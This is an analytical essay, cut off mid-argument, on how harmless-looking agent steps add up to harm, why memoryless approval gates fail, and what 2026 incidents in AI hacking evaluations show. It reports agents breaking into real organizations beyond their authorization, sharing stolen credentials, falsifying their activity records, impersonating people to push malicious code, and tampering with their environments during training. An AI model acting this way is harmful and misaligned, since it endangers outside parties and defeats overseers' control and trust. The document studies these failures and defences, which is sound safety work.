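- If the agent sends and then reads, the agency receives a blank form and the records stay inside the company. This is harmless.
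- If the agent reads and then sends, the agency receives the records. This is a leak.

A memoryless check gives each request a fixed answer, either allow or block, so it can't distinguish the harmless trajectory from the harmful one, which contains the same two requests in a different order. To let the harmless trajectory through, it has to allow both requests, which lets the harmful trajectory through too. To stop the leak, it has to block at least one request, which also stops the harmless trajectory.

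The proof holds however the check reaches its answers, so a more intelligent check would not help. A panel of privacy lawyers would do no better if they received one request at a time and forgot each before the next. Randomizing the check's decisions does not help either. If the check allows reading with probability p and sending with probability q, independently, each trajectory gets through with probability p × q. The company must therefore choose between an agent that may leak the records and one that cannot do the job.

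The proof does not apply to a check that uses the agent's history, even though such a check still judges one step at a time. When the "send" request arrives, the agent has read the customer records only in the harmful trajectory, so a single yes-or-no entry for whether it has read them is enough to tell the two trajectories apart. A check that opened the attachment would also work, because the file's contents reflect what the agent did earlier. *ToolSafe* (2026) includes this history in its definition of the safety check for a tool call, which takes as input the proposed action, all earlier actions and results, and the user's request.

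*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyzes such a check as a gate that decides whether to allow each action before it happens, cannot undo anything it has allowed, and must never interfere with a trajectory that obeys the rule. Ray proves that the gate can enforce a rule if and only if every violation becomes certain at some definite step and the gate has the right kind of memory to recognize that step. The rule "No personal details leave the company" meets the first condition, because any trajectory that breaks it contains a first email that does so, which the gate can block.

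A gate that allows or blocks each action cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." It must decide on the payment before anyone can tell whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, it cannot take the money back, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) raises a similar problem with guard models, which are language models that check an agent's behavior. They mostly check for forbidden actions, but an agent can avoid all of those and still fail to do something it was required to do.

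Ray's theorem also assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal details?" In practice, another model usually has to answer them, and it makes mistakes. Real checks also have limited memory. The one in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, the full details of the proposed tool call and at most 20 earlier steps, so at the 24th step it no longer receives the first three. If the agent read the customer records at step 2 and nothing since has mentioned them, the check has no more record of it than a check with no memory would.

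### Four mechanisms

Acceptable steps can add up to harm in at least four ways, and a check has to remember something different for each.

The feedback leak combines access to private data with a way to send it out. Each is harmless without the other, but most useful office agents have both. Reading the data once and then sending one email is enough. Other pairs of permissions carry the same risk. An agent that can both change a supplier's bank details and pay invoices can send money to the wrong account through two ordinary-looking actions, which is why accounting departments have long given those two jobs to different people.

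Accumulation depends on the quantity of actions rather than their order. Suppose an agent may refund up to $50 without asking anyone, and a storm delays a few hundred parcels. The agent gives 400 customers $45 each, spending $18,000 by evening. Each refund was within the limit and had a good reason. A version of the two-trajectory proof applies here. One $45 refund and a long run of identical ones are made of the same action, so a memoryless check cannot allow the single refund and stop the run. Ray's example is a rule that caps the total an agent may transfer to any one recipient in a day, which a gate can enforce by keeping a running sum for each recipient. Some accumulated harms are harder to count than money, such as when hundreds of small edits gradually weaken a program.

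An agent can also lose context between steps. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so on long tasks the surrounding program often replaces older parts of the record with a summary. Suppose that at step 5 the agent reads a note in the database: "Contains home addresses. Remove before sharing." By step 60 the summary includes only the fact that the feedback is in the working file, and the agent emails the file. That was a reasonable choice based on the summary, even though the agent had read the note an hour earlier. A history-based check would help here only if it kept its own full record, because the note is missing from the agent's summary.

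Finally, the steps can be divided among several agents, or among several sessions of one agent. For example, one agent without email access collects feedback and saves it to a shared folder. Every evening, another department's agent, which has no access to the database, emails new files in that folder to the agency. As before, the leak combines access to the data with a way to send it out, but neither agent's trajectory contains both, so even a perfect check of each agent's history would miss it.

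Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a proof of this. The model consists of capabilities and rules of the form "anyone who has all of these can also get that". Let u₁ be reading the records, u₂ be emailing outsiders and f be the leak, with a single rule:

u₁ and u₂ together give f.

An agent with only u₁ can never reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can. So a company can test each of its agents, find that none can leak anything, and still have a leak when they work together. Spera admits that the mathematics is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades.

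Spera, who works at an AI company and has a provisional patent on a method for finding such combinations, also found this "and" structure in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tool-use tasks from public test sets. These are ordinary dependencies, such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check, so the figure measures how common combinations are in agents' work, not how often they are dangerous.

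*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about agents that pass requests to one another. It adds that a monitor with access to every agent's context would reduce the problem to the single-agent one. That may be feasible within one company, but the agents may belong to different companies, each with its own safety mechanisms and good reasons not to let the others read its records.

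### A bad step that nobody noticed

Some harm that looks cumulative comes from one plainly wrong step that nobody caught. If the agent had sent the customer records to a stranger because it mistyped the agency's address, a reviewer could have compared the address with the contact list and rejected the email. The reviewer would not have needed to remember any earlier steps.

A rough test for cumulative harm is to show a careful reviewer the step alone, along with the rules that apply to it. If the reviewer would reject it, the remedy is a better check on single steps. If the reviewer would approve it and object only after learning what came before, the harm is cumulative and such a check will not help.

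*LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against written rules, similarly distinguishes calls that are wrong whatever else has happened, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, from calls that are wrong only because an earlier step is missing, such as cancelling a flight before looking up its details. When agents worked without the system on τ²-bench, a test in which they serve simulated customers, a judge model found a rule-breaking call in 9.7 percent of episodes. That figure combines both kinds of violation, as does most published evidence.

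### Evidence from tool calls

In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that go wrong when nobody is attacking them. In the benchmark's trajectories, the user's request is harmless, the tools work as described and no one has planted misleading text. The set contains 596 trajectories, 430 risky and 166 safe, averaging 24 steps.

Most of these trajectories are artificial. The researchers wrote 30 starting environments, such as banking and travel booking, and had a language model generate safe trajectories in them. To make a risky one, they picked one to three points in a safe trajectory, changed the agent's behavior there and had the model rewrite the full trajectory. Three people reviewed every candidate, and the researchers kept only those all three accepted. They based another 60 trajectories on patterns from a company's internal audits of its office agents.

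The researchers then measured how well language models could judge the finished trajectories, using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses real problems or raises false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 at deciding whether a trajectory was unsafe, compared with 91 for trained people. At finding the risky steps it scored 59, compared with 90 for people, even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. When the task also required naming which of five broad kinds of failure had occurred, the model's score dropped to 46 and people's to 82.

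Another test cut off each unsafe trajectory just after its first risky action, to imitate a monitor that must judge before the task ends. The best model scored 64 at telling these from safe beginnings. The mix of cases differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the models relied partly on what happened after the risky step.

These results are not good evidence about cumulative harm, because *HINTBench* deliberately put faults in particular steps. The models could often tell that something had gone wrong without being able to say where, as we would expect if no single step were at fault, but many of the faulty steps were plainly bad. In one example, the user asks the agent to compare hotels and it books one. In another, the agent tries to edit a document that it only has permission to read. Carefully checking that one step against the user's request and the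 agent's permissions could have stopped either action.

Two of the five kinds of failure come closer to cumulative harm. "Procedural" failures include transferring money without first confirming the recipient, when the same transfer would have been fine after confirmation. "State" failures occur when the agent loses track of what has happened, for instance by repeating an action or treating a failed email as sent. These come closest here to being evidence for loss of context, but the category is broader, since an agent can also misreport a failure it read about only one step earlier.

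*HINTBench* also cannot show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how many failures to include. *ATBench*, by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), has the same limitation. It contains 1,000 shorter trajectories, about half of them unsafe. In some, an early action looks harmless but becomes dangerous several turns later, which is much closer to the feedback example. GPT-5.4 got an F1 score of 77 at separating safe trajectories from unsafe ones. But the set includes deliberate attacks as well as agents' own mistakes, and its labels apply only to whole trajectories. Real incidents are a better guide to what agents do outside simulations.

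### Evidence from code edits

The evidence on repeated code edits is more direct because researchers can measure the code after every step. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of C and Java code that experts and automated tools had found free of vulnerabilities (weaknesses that attackers can exploit). They asked GPT-4o to improve each piece ten times in a row, each time giving it the latest version. They did this with four kinds of request: make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or just make it better. This produced 400 versions, with no human corrections in between.

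The code became less secure over successive rounds, averaging 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6 percent after five rounds. Since the original samples had no known vulnerabilities, that increase must be relative to an early round. Asking for better security gave the best results, but it still introduced 38 of the 387 vulnerabilities found.

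According to an appendix, the first three rounds differed significantly from the last three, but no round differed significantly from the one after it. A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one might therefore have noticed little, even as the code became steadily less secure.

That pattern is consistent with accumulation, but it does not prove that the individual edits were acceptable. With only 40 chains of edits, a real difference between neighboring rounds could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The case studies also include edits that no competent reviewer should have approved. In one, GPT-4o was asked to make the code faster, and in the first round it removed the bounds checks that stop a program from writing outside its own memory. The study probably recorded both slow decline and plain mistakes.

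*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) later tested a check at every step, using 24 code samples in Python and Java and again ten rounds of changes. Without any check, 43.7 percent of GPT-4o's 96 chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. The researchers then had an automated scanner search GPT-5-Nano's code for known kinds of vulnerability after each round, and the program rejected any change that added one.

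With the gate in place, the scanner found no chain that ended with more serious vulnerabilities than it began with. But the researchers also had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare the code at the beginning and end of each chain. In 20.8 percent of the chains with the gate, it found that the code had gained security problems of a kind the scanner could not detect, compared with 12.5 percent without the gate.

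This fits the formal definition closely. Every accepted edit passed its check, but in a fifth of the chains the code as a whole became less secure. One example began with a request to "simplify the code", and the model deleted a function that validated user input. The scanner reported nothing because it detects unsafe code rather than missing safeguards, and the remaining database queries were still written safely.

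A human reviewer who compared the two versions and knew what the function was for might have objected to the deletion at once. An edit that passes the scanner as one step in a cumulative harm can still be an obvious mistake to an expert.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gate made matters worse because the model took a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted bigger changes. Their figures give this little support. The model added and deleted almost as many lines in total with the gate (71,348) as without it (71,998). If each method ran on 96 chains, as in the rest of the study, the difference is 20 chains against 12, which could be chance. The safer conclusion is that the gate did not reduce the hidden damage.

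The full system reduced it to 2.1 percent. Among other things, the system kept a list of the code's protective parts, such as validation functions and permission checks, and rejected edits that removed important ones. The list is a simple memory of what earlier versions contained.

### Evidence from messages

In a conversation, each reply from the model is a step, and people can deliberately split a harmful request across several steps. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested whether models give more harmful help when a user asks for it in stages. They took malicious goals from existing test sets and used a language model to turn each into a plan of about four stages. Another model then played the user, following the plan and adapting each message to the previous reply.

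The table shows the share of 132 malicious goals for which the assistant produced something harmful. It compares a single request for the whole goal with a conversation, then adds two protections to the conversation. These are gpt-oss-safeguard, the most effective existing guard model in the study, and TrajSafe, a monitor the researchers built.

| Assistant | Single request | Conversation | With gpt-oss-safeguard | With TrajSafe |
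|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 86.4% | 29.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 42.4% | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.4% | 6.1% | 0.8% |

GPT-5-mini gave no harmful answer when it received a whole goal at once, but it helped with 19 of the same goals in conversation. Some of this increase may be because a conversation with four or more replies gives the assistant more chances to produce something harmful than a single request does. Some of the harmful replies may also have been bad enough to reject individually. Still, a rise from zero to one in seven for the best-protected model suggests that a goal is much easier to judge when it is stated in full than when it is split into pieces.

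TrajSafe is a small language model that reads the conversation before each of the assistant's replies. Its input doesn't include the user's real goal. It can either do nothing or give the assistant an instruction, such as to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details, steer toward a safer goal or refuse.

The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns from a numerical reward. The reward for a whole conversation was

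R = ½(1 − h) + ½s,

where h is the harmfulness of the conversation, from 0 to 1, and s is a score for intervening the right amount. If the user's goal was harmless, s was 1 for complete silence and at most 0.3 otherwise. If the goal was malicious, s was 0 for silence and 1 for one or two interventions, and it fell by 0.3 for each further one. A monitor that objected to everything would therefore score badly, as would one that never objected.

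In tests with harmless users, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused in 8.9 percent of conversations without protection and only slightly more, 11.6 percent, with TrajSafe, compared with 55.5 percent with gpt-oss-safeguard. On malicious tasks from AgentHarm, a test set not used to train it, TrajSafe cut Llama's harmful conversations from 73 to 15 percent. All of these tests used simulated users, text without tools and a single session, so they don't cover an agent that reads a database on Monday and sends an email on Tuesday. An attacker who knew how TrajSafe worked might also find ways around it.

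Like TrajSafe, gpt-oss-safeguard received the full conversation so far at every turn, so the difference between them cannot come from memory. The two-trajectory proof shows that a check without memory is bound to fail, but a check that has the whole record can still fail to recognize where the steps are leading.

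## Did the agent incidents of 2026 contain a step that a gate could have stopped?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of real organizations and tried to deceive real people, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed cases from their own testing in enough detail to look for a step where an approval gate could have stopped the harm.

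The steps differ in how much a reviewer would have needed to know in order to object:

- A step is wrong on its face if the request alone is enough to reject it, whatever the task. An example is inventing a fake person to trick a stranger.
- A step is wrong given the authorization if the reviewer also has to know what the agent was allowed to do. Breaking into a server is the purpose of a hacking test, but only if the testers supplied the server.
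- A step is wrong as part of a sequence if the reviewer would object only after learning what came before, as with cumulative harm.

A check with no record of earlier steps can catch a step that is obviously wrong by itself. With an accurate list of what the agent may do, it can also catch a step that exceeds the agent's authorization. A check needs a record of earlier steps only to catch harmful sequences in which each step looks acceptable by itself.

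### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a server that OpenAI had provided for downloading software.

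METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used this message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes, which makes the finer details less certain.

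The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag not obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the supposed scorer worked, whereas OpenAI emphasizes their search for ready-made solutions.

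The table sorts the main steps. Neither OpenAI nor METR classifies them this way, and some could arguably go in a different class.

| Date | What agents did | How it was wrong | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file | As part of a sequence | Nobody, until a team at OpenAI saw similar activity around 26 May |
| By 26 May | Reached the internet from a training run that was meant to be sealed off | Given the authorization | The same team, at about the same time |
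| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the shared server | Given the authorization | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue |
| 10 July | Found strangers' Hugging Face credentials online and passed them around | Given the authorization | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's systems and took private data | Given the authorization | Hugging Face, which shut them out on 13 July |
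| 8 to 13 July | Falsified parts of their own activity records | On its face | Nobody at OpenAI |

The first note comes closest to cumulative harm. The agent wrote that it was looking for a file and asked others to upload it if they found it. The agent used access that OpenAI had given it, and the request would have looked harmless to most reviewers. The server became a place to exchange stolen credentials and plan attacks only later, as other agents found the notes and replied. A rule against any contact between agents would still have caught the first note.

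Almost every action that did direct damage went beyond the agents' authorization. They had permission to attack a target program, and Hugging Face was not the target. They often acknowledged this in their written reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in.

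Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. A gate could have stopped the attack without anyone determining what the agents intended, because it would only have needed to check whether the servers belonged to someone else.

The agents also created their own approval gates, using words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work. One agent that came across someone's email credentials asked the others for consent before writing to a researcher, and ethical objections stopped the plan. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. The other agents were not entitled to give permission to use Hugging Face's systems, so their approval was not authorization. An AI agent that METR used to review a malicious code change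 still suggested that the change was less worrying because the message board had approved it.

### The approvals that people gave

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, some of which reached people who could have stopped the tests. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

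On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked the server out, responders found that agents had administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and paused some tests. On 7 July it approved restarting the tests. By the next day, agents had reached the internet and were leaving messages for one another again.

This restart went through a full approval gate, since work had stopped and people with authority allowed it to continue. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though the staff who investigated on 27 June had seen it. They approved the restart without complete information, like a president acting on a false warning.

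A gate on individual tool calls might have worked better. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI did not use this mode in these tests. It later ran the reviewer on records from the incident and found, in preliminary experiments, that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

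That is the most direct evidence that a gate could have recognized individual steps. It is limited because OpenAI already knew these records came from an attack, and it doesn't include a false alarm rate for ordinary work. Even flagging most of the dangerous actions might not have been enough. The agents shared what they found, so a single agent that got past the reviewer could have passed stolen credentials to hundreds of others.

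The falsified records raise a different problem, because an approval gate works only if the action that runs is the one the reviewer approved. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent appeared to run one command while a different one ran. The ones it found were small tests, obvious to anyone who looked, but agents that had learned to do this could get approval for one action and run another.

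### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a model had broken into a real organization's systems. The six runs affected three organizations, and the earliest incident dated from April. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

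Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In each run, the model eventually recognized that the system was real and carried on.

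In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then identified the company as real and stopped.

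These steps look wrong when compared with the authorization, which rested on a false statement. Anthropic had told the models that everything they could reach was part of the simulation, and they had permission to attack whatever they found in it. A reviewer who received the same instructions could have approved each attack for the same reason. Even asking the staff at Anthropic or Irregular might not have helped, since neither company knew that the connection was open.

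A gate could have avoided the mistake by using information from outside the prompt, such as a list of the test's own machines. It could then have held any request for an address not on the list. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

Mythos 5's run also shows how earlier steps can help a reviewer judge a later one. The model went to great lengths to open the accounts it needed, and at one point tried to get money for a phone number. A test designer could fake any single website the model encountered, but Anthropic believes that a human participant who had gone to such lengths would probably have realized that the package registry was real.

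Early in the run, the model also reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment must be fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never returned to the question. So the run contained a recognizable moment when the model was about to publish malicious code in what might have been a public registry. A person asked to approve the package at that point could have checked whether the registry was public.

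### AISI's 122 runs

AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. It tested seven models on hacking simulated networks, over 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the count overstates how many separate things went wrong.

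In that effort, the agent tried to put malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, where outsiders can propose changes but a maintainer has to approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

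The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to AISI's technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. A gate that enforced only AISI's written restrictions would therefore have blocked nothing they did there. But a reviewer would not have needed a rule to see that impersonating people to get malicious code into public software is wrong. Some of the earlier steps, such as reading about the project's maintainers, would have looked acceptable on their own.

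In this case a gate stopped the code, because the maintainer refused it despite pressure from the fake identities. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The gate that worked belonged to the project, not to AISI. AISI's security team learned of the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, from unusual data leaving a test machine. The team then stopped every run within about an hour.

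### Many recognizable steps, in no single place

In every one of these cases, an agent took at least one step that affected a system or a person outside its task. Such a step can be recognized even if the steps before it looked innocent, so the claim that harm by agents has no identifiable moment is too strong. The claim fits the first note on OpenAI's shared server, but not the use of a stranger's password or the publication of malicious code.

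OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several boundaries its agents had to cross: unauthorized communication, attacks on shared infrastructure, internet access and access to outside companies' systems. A gate at any of these could have stopped an individual agent. The later gates would not have required subtle judgment, because an ExploitGym task gives an agent no reason to log in to a stranger's account.

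But the crossings did not form a chokepoint. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and they found several ways to reach the internet. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, others used it the same day. Removing that agent would probably have delayed the attack by only a few hours. A gate would have had to cover a kind of act, such as any contact with a system outside the test, for every agent and every route.

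Restricting outside contact is easier in a hacking test than in most work. OpenAI could have blocked all outside contact during ExploitGym, and its agents could still have done the assigned task. An office agent contacts outsiders all day, so requiring approval for each contact would give the approver too many requests to handle. A gate that covered only unapproved addresses would not have stopped the customer feedback leak, which went to an approved one.

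The speed of the Hugging Face attack would also have made approval after an alert difficult. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one of Hugging Face's server programs to having administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### What goes unreported

These cases are not a fair sample of the harm agents do. People learned of them because an agent entered a system it shouldn't have or sent out data that set off an alert. An agent that slowly weakens a program through hundreds of reasonable edits may never do either.

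The searches that followed were biased toward the same kind of event. Anthropic looked for runs in which a model had reached the internet, so it could not have found a harmful run that stayed within the test. METR's largest set of transcripts came from agents that had used the main message board. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for "comparable behaviour", which probably means more actions against outsiders. Public records have a similar bias. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, cites the unauthorized access to justify its label.

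Uneven reporting could make slow harms look rarer than they are, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose agents cause 100 harms a year by breaking into something and 1,000 by slow accumulation. If people report half of the break-ins but only 1 in 100 of the slow harms, the public record will contain 50 break-ins and 10 slow harms. Five in six reports would then describe an agent crossing a recognizable boundary, even though slow harms were ten times as common.

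The real figures could be the other way round. A lack of reports is not evidence that slow harms are common, and anyone who claims they are needs to find examples. But Anthropic's cases suggest that even obvious violations are rarely reported. Its models had broken into three companies, one as early as April, and nobody noticed until Anthropic went looking in late July.

OpenAI's investigation also found a problem that built up slowly during training. Its agents sometimes got around a broken or impossible task by tampering with the computer system they were working in, and training rewarded them for succeeding. In one case, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular time but provided no way to set it, so the agent took full control of its machine and changed the time from there. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, OpenAI found that such tampering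 became more common as training went on. The agents had also begun to share much more serious information with one another.

Many of the individual acts were plain violations that a reviewer could have rejected, so the harm was only partly cumulative. But the model also changed over thousands of tasks, with no particular moment when someone would have raised an alarm. OpenAI measured this change only after the break-in, when it reexamined millions of records from past training and testing.

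Reviewers could estimate slow harm better by choosing ordinary agent runs at random, whether or not they had set off an alert, and comparing the systems involved before and after each run. They could check whether a program had lost protections, whether private data had moved to places where more people could read it, and whether an agent had ended up with more access than it started with. None of the organizations reports having done this.

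## Does any single decision lie behind an agent's harmful course of action?

If an agent emails several thousand customers' home addresses to a design agency, there may be no answer when someone at the company asks who decided to send them. Even if somebody did decide, the leak might still have happened if they had decided otherwise.

### Three meanings of "decision"

To decide can mean to choose an option, to form an intention, or to authorize an act. An intention settles what a person will do and shapes their actions until they have done it. Only someone entitled to give permission can authorize an act. These three kinds of decision often happen separately. A bank manager who approves a loan for a new kitchen authorizes the loan without intending to build anything, and someone who resolves to get fit may not yet have chosen between running and swimming.

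A president who orders a nuclear strike picks an option, commits the country to carrying it out and gives the permission required to launch, all in one decision. Anyone who wants to stop the strike therefore knows which decision to stop. At Hiroshima, however, the military chose when to drop the bomb, as *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025) points out.

In an agent's work, authorization, intention and the choice of action usually come from different parties. In the customer feedback leak, an administrator had authorized the agent to use the database and the email account, perhaps months earlier. The user intended the agency to get a summary. The model chose to send an email with the whole working file attached, which disclosed home addresses that nobody had intended to disclose.

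Even the model's choice was a choice only in a limited sense, since the model selected one tool call from many possible ones but may not have compared them. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Given the same record, the agent might therefore attach the working file in one run and a one-page summary in another.

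### Five candidates

The table lists five places where someone might look for the decision behind the feedback leak.

| Candidate | Who decides | What they know at that moment | Would a refusal have prevented the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The user | The goal, but not the steps | Yes, but the company would have no summary |
| The grant of permissions | An administrator | Which tools the agent gets, but not this task | Yes, if they had withheld either the database or outside email |
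| The agent's plan | The model, if it makes a plan | The goal and whatever it has read so far | Only if the agent did not then send the file anyway |
| The last harmful step | The model | Its current record, which may have lost the warning about addresses | Yes, unless the agent then sent the file another way |
| The choice to deploy | The company's managers | How often such agents go wrong on average | Yes, but the company would lose all the agent's other work too |

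The user had no reason to withhold the instruction, because asking for a summary of customer feedback is reasonable. Tests by Guo and colleagues suggest that an approval gate at this point works better against a malicious user who states the whole goal at once.

The administrator could have prevented the leak most reliably but knew the least about it, because they were setting up a tool for dozens of tasks and had never heard of this one. The philosopher Blomberg argues that a person who intentionally creates the conditions for someone else's free and intentional act, and thereby causes it, can be fully blameworthy for that act even without authorizing it. This would apply to an administrator who set up an agent in the hope that it would leak. It is much less clear that it applies to one who only made a leak possible, or that a model's tool call is a free and intentional act.

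The agent's plan might have been to read the feedback, sort it by topic and share the results. An approver would not have objected. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plan beforehand on their message board, so someone who read and rejected it would have been rejecting the harm itself. The agents could still have made another plan.

The last harmful step in the leak is easy to find because the addresses left the company in one email. It is harder to find when harm accumulates. With the 400 refunds, refusing the last one would only reduce the total from $18,000 to $17,955.

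Managers deciding whether to deploy an agent mostly have to rely on averages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against its developers' intentions. This comparison helps a company choose between the two models, but it doesn't help predict which email will contain the addresses. Deployment can still have an approval gate, such as the alignment evaluation OpenAI now uses, which can block models like Astra from internal use.

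### One action, several descriptions

The people involved may have been deciding about the same act under different descriptions, so these candidates may not be competing answers to one question. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe worked out how one act can have several descriptions.

In Anscombe's example, a man pumps drinking water into the tank of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a deadly cumulative poison, and the people in the house will notice nothing until it is too late to cure them. The man moves his arm, works the pump, refills the tank and poisons the household. Anscombe concluded that these are four descriptions of one action. Each description takes in more of the circumstances than the one before, and Millgram compares them to Russian dolls.

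An action can be intentional under one of these descriptions and unintentional under another. Anscombe would ask the man "Why?" to find out which descriptions his action is intentional under. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives his answers: he is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and pumping because he is refilling the supply. If he knows about the poison and wants the household dead, he can add that he is refilling the supply to kill them. If he doesn't know about the poison, refilling the supply is his last answer, even though his arm moves in the same way.

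Donald Davidson gave a similar example in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. Davidson counted this as one action too. In a later paper, "Agency", he argued that a person is the agent of an act if it is intentional under at least one description. So alerting the prowler was something the man did, although he didn't mean to.

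In the same way, sending a file to the agency, sharing customer feedback and disclosing thousands of home addresses were one action. If the program had held the email for approval, the request would probably have described it as sending a file. An approver who clicked "yes" would have authorized the email without considering that it disclosed home addresses.

Anscombe also asked when exactly the man poisons the household, since nobody is ill yet while he pumps. Someone who could stop him at that point would have to act on a description that only later events make fully true. An approver has the same difficulty with an early step in an agent's work.

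The theory fits agents badly in two respects. First, Anscombe could ask the man "Why?" because people normally know what they are doing without watching themselves do it. A language model will also produce a reason when asked, but that reason may have played no part in producing the tool call. Second, some cumulative harm involves more than one action. "Giving away $18,000" describes the whole series of 400 refunds and is not a wider description of any one refund.

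### Harm that nobody decided on

The search for a single decision may fail because no such decision exists. The sociologist Carol Weiss found something similar when she studied how officials used research. In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), she describes interviews she and two colleagues held with 155 senior people in American mental health agencies. In trial interviews, they asked what kinds of decisions the officials made, but the question caused so much discomfort that the researchers dropped it. One official, asked a milder version, replied, "I decide to answer or not answer various pieces of correspondence."

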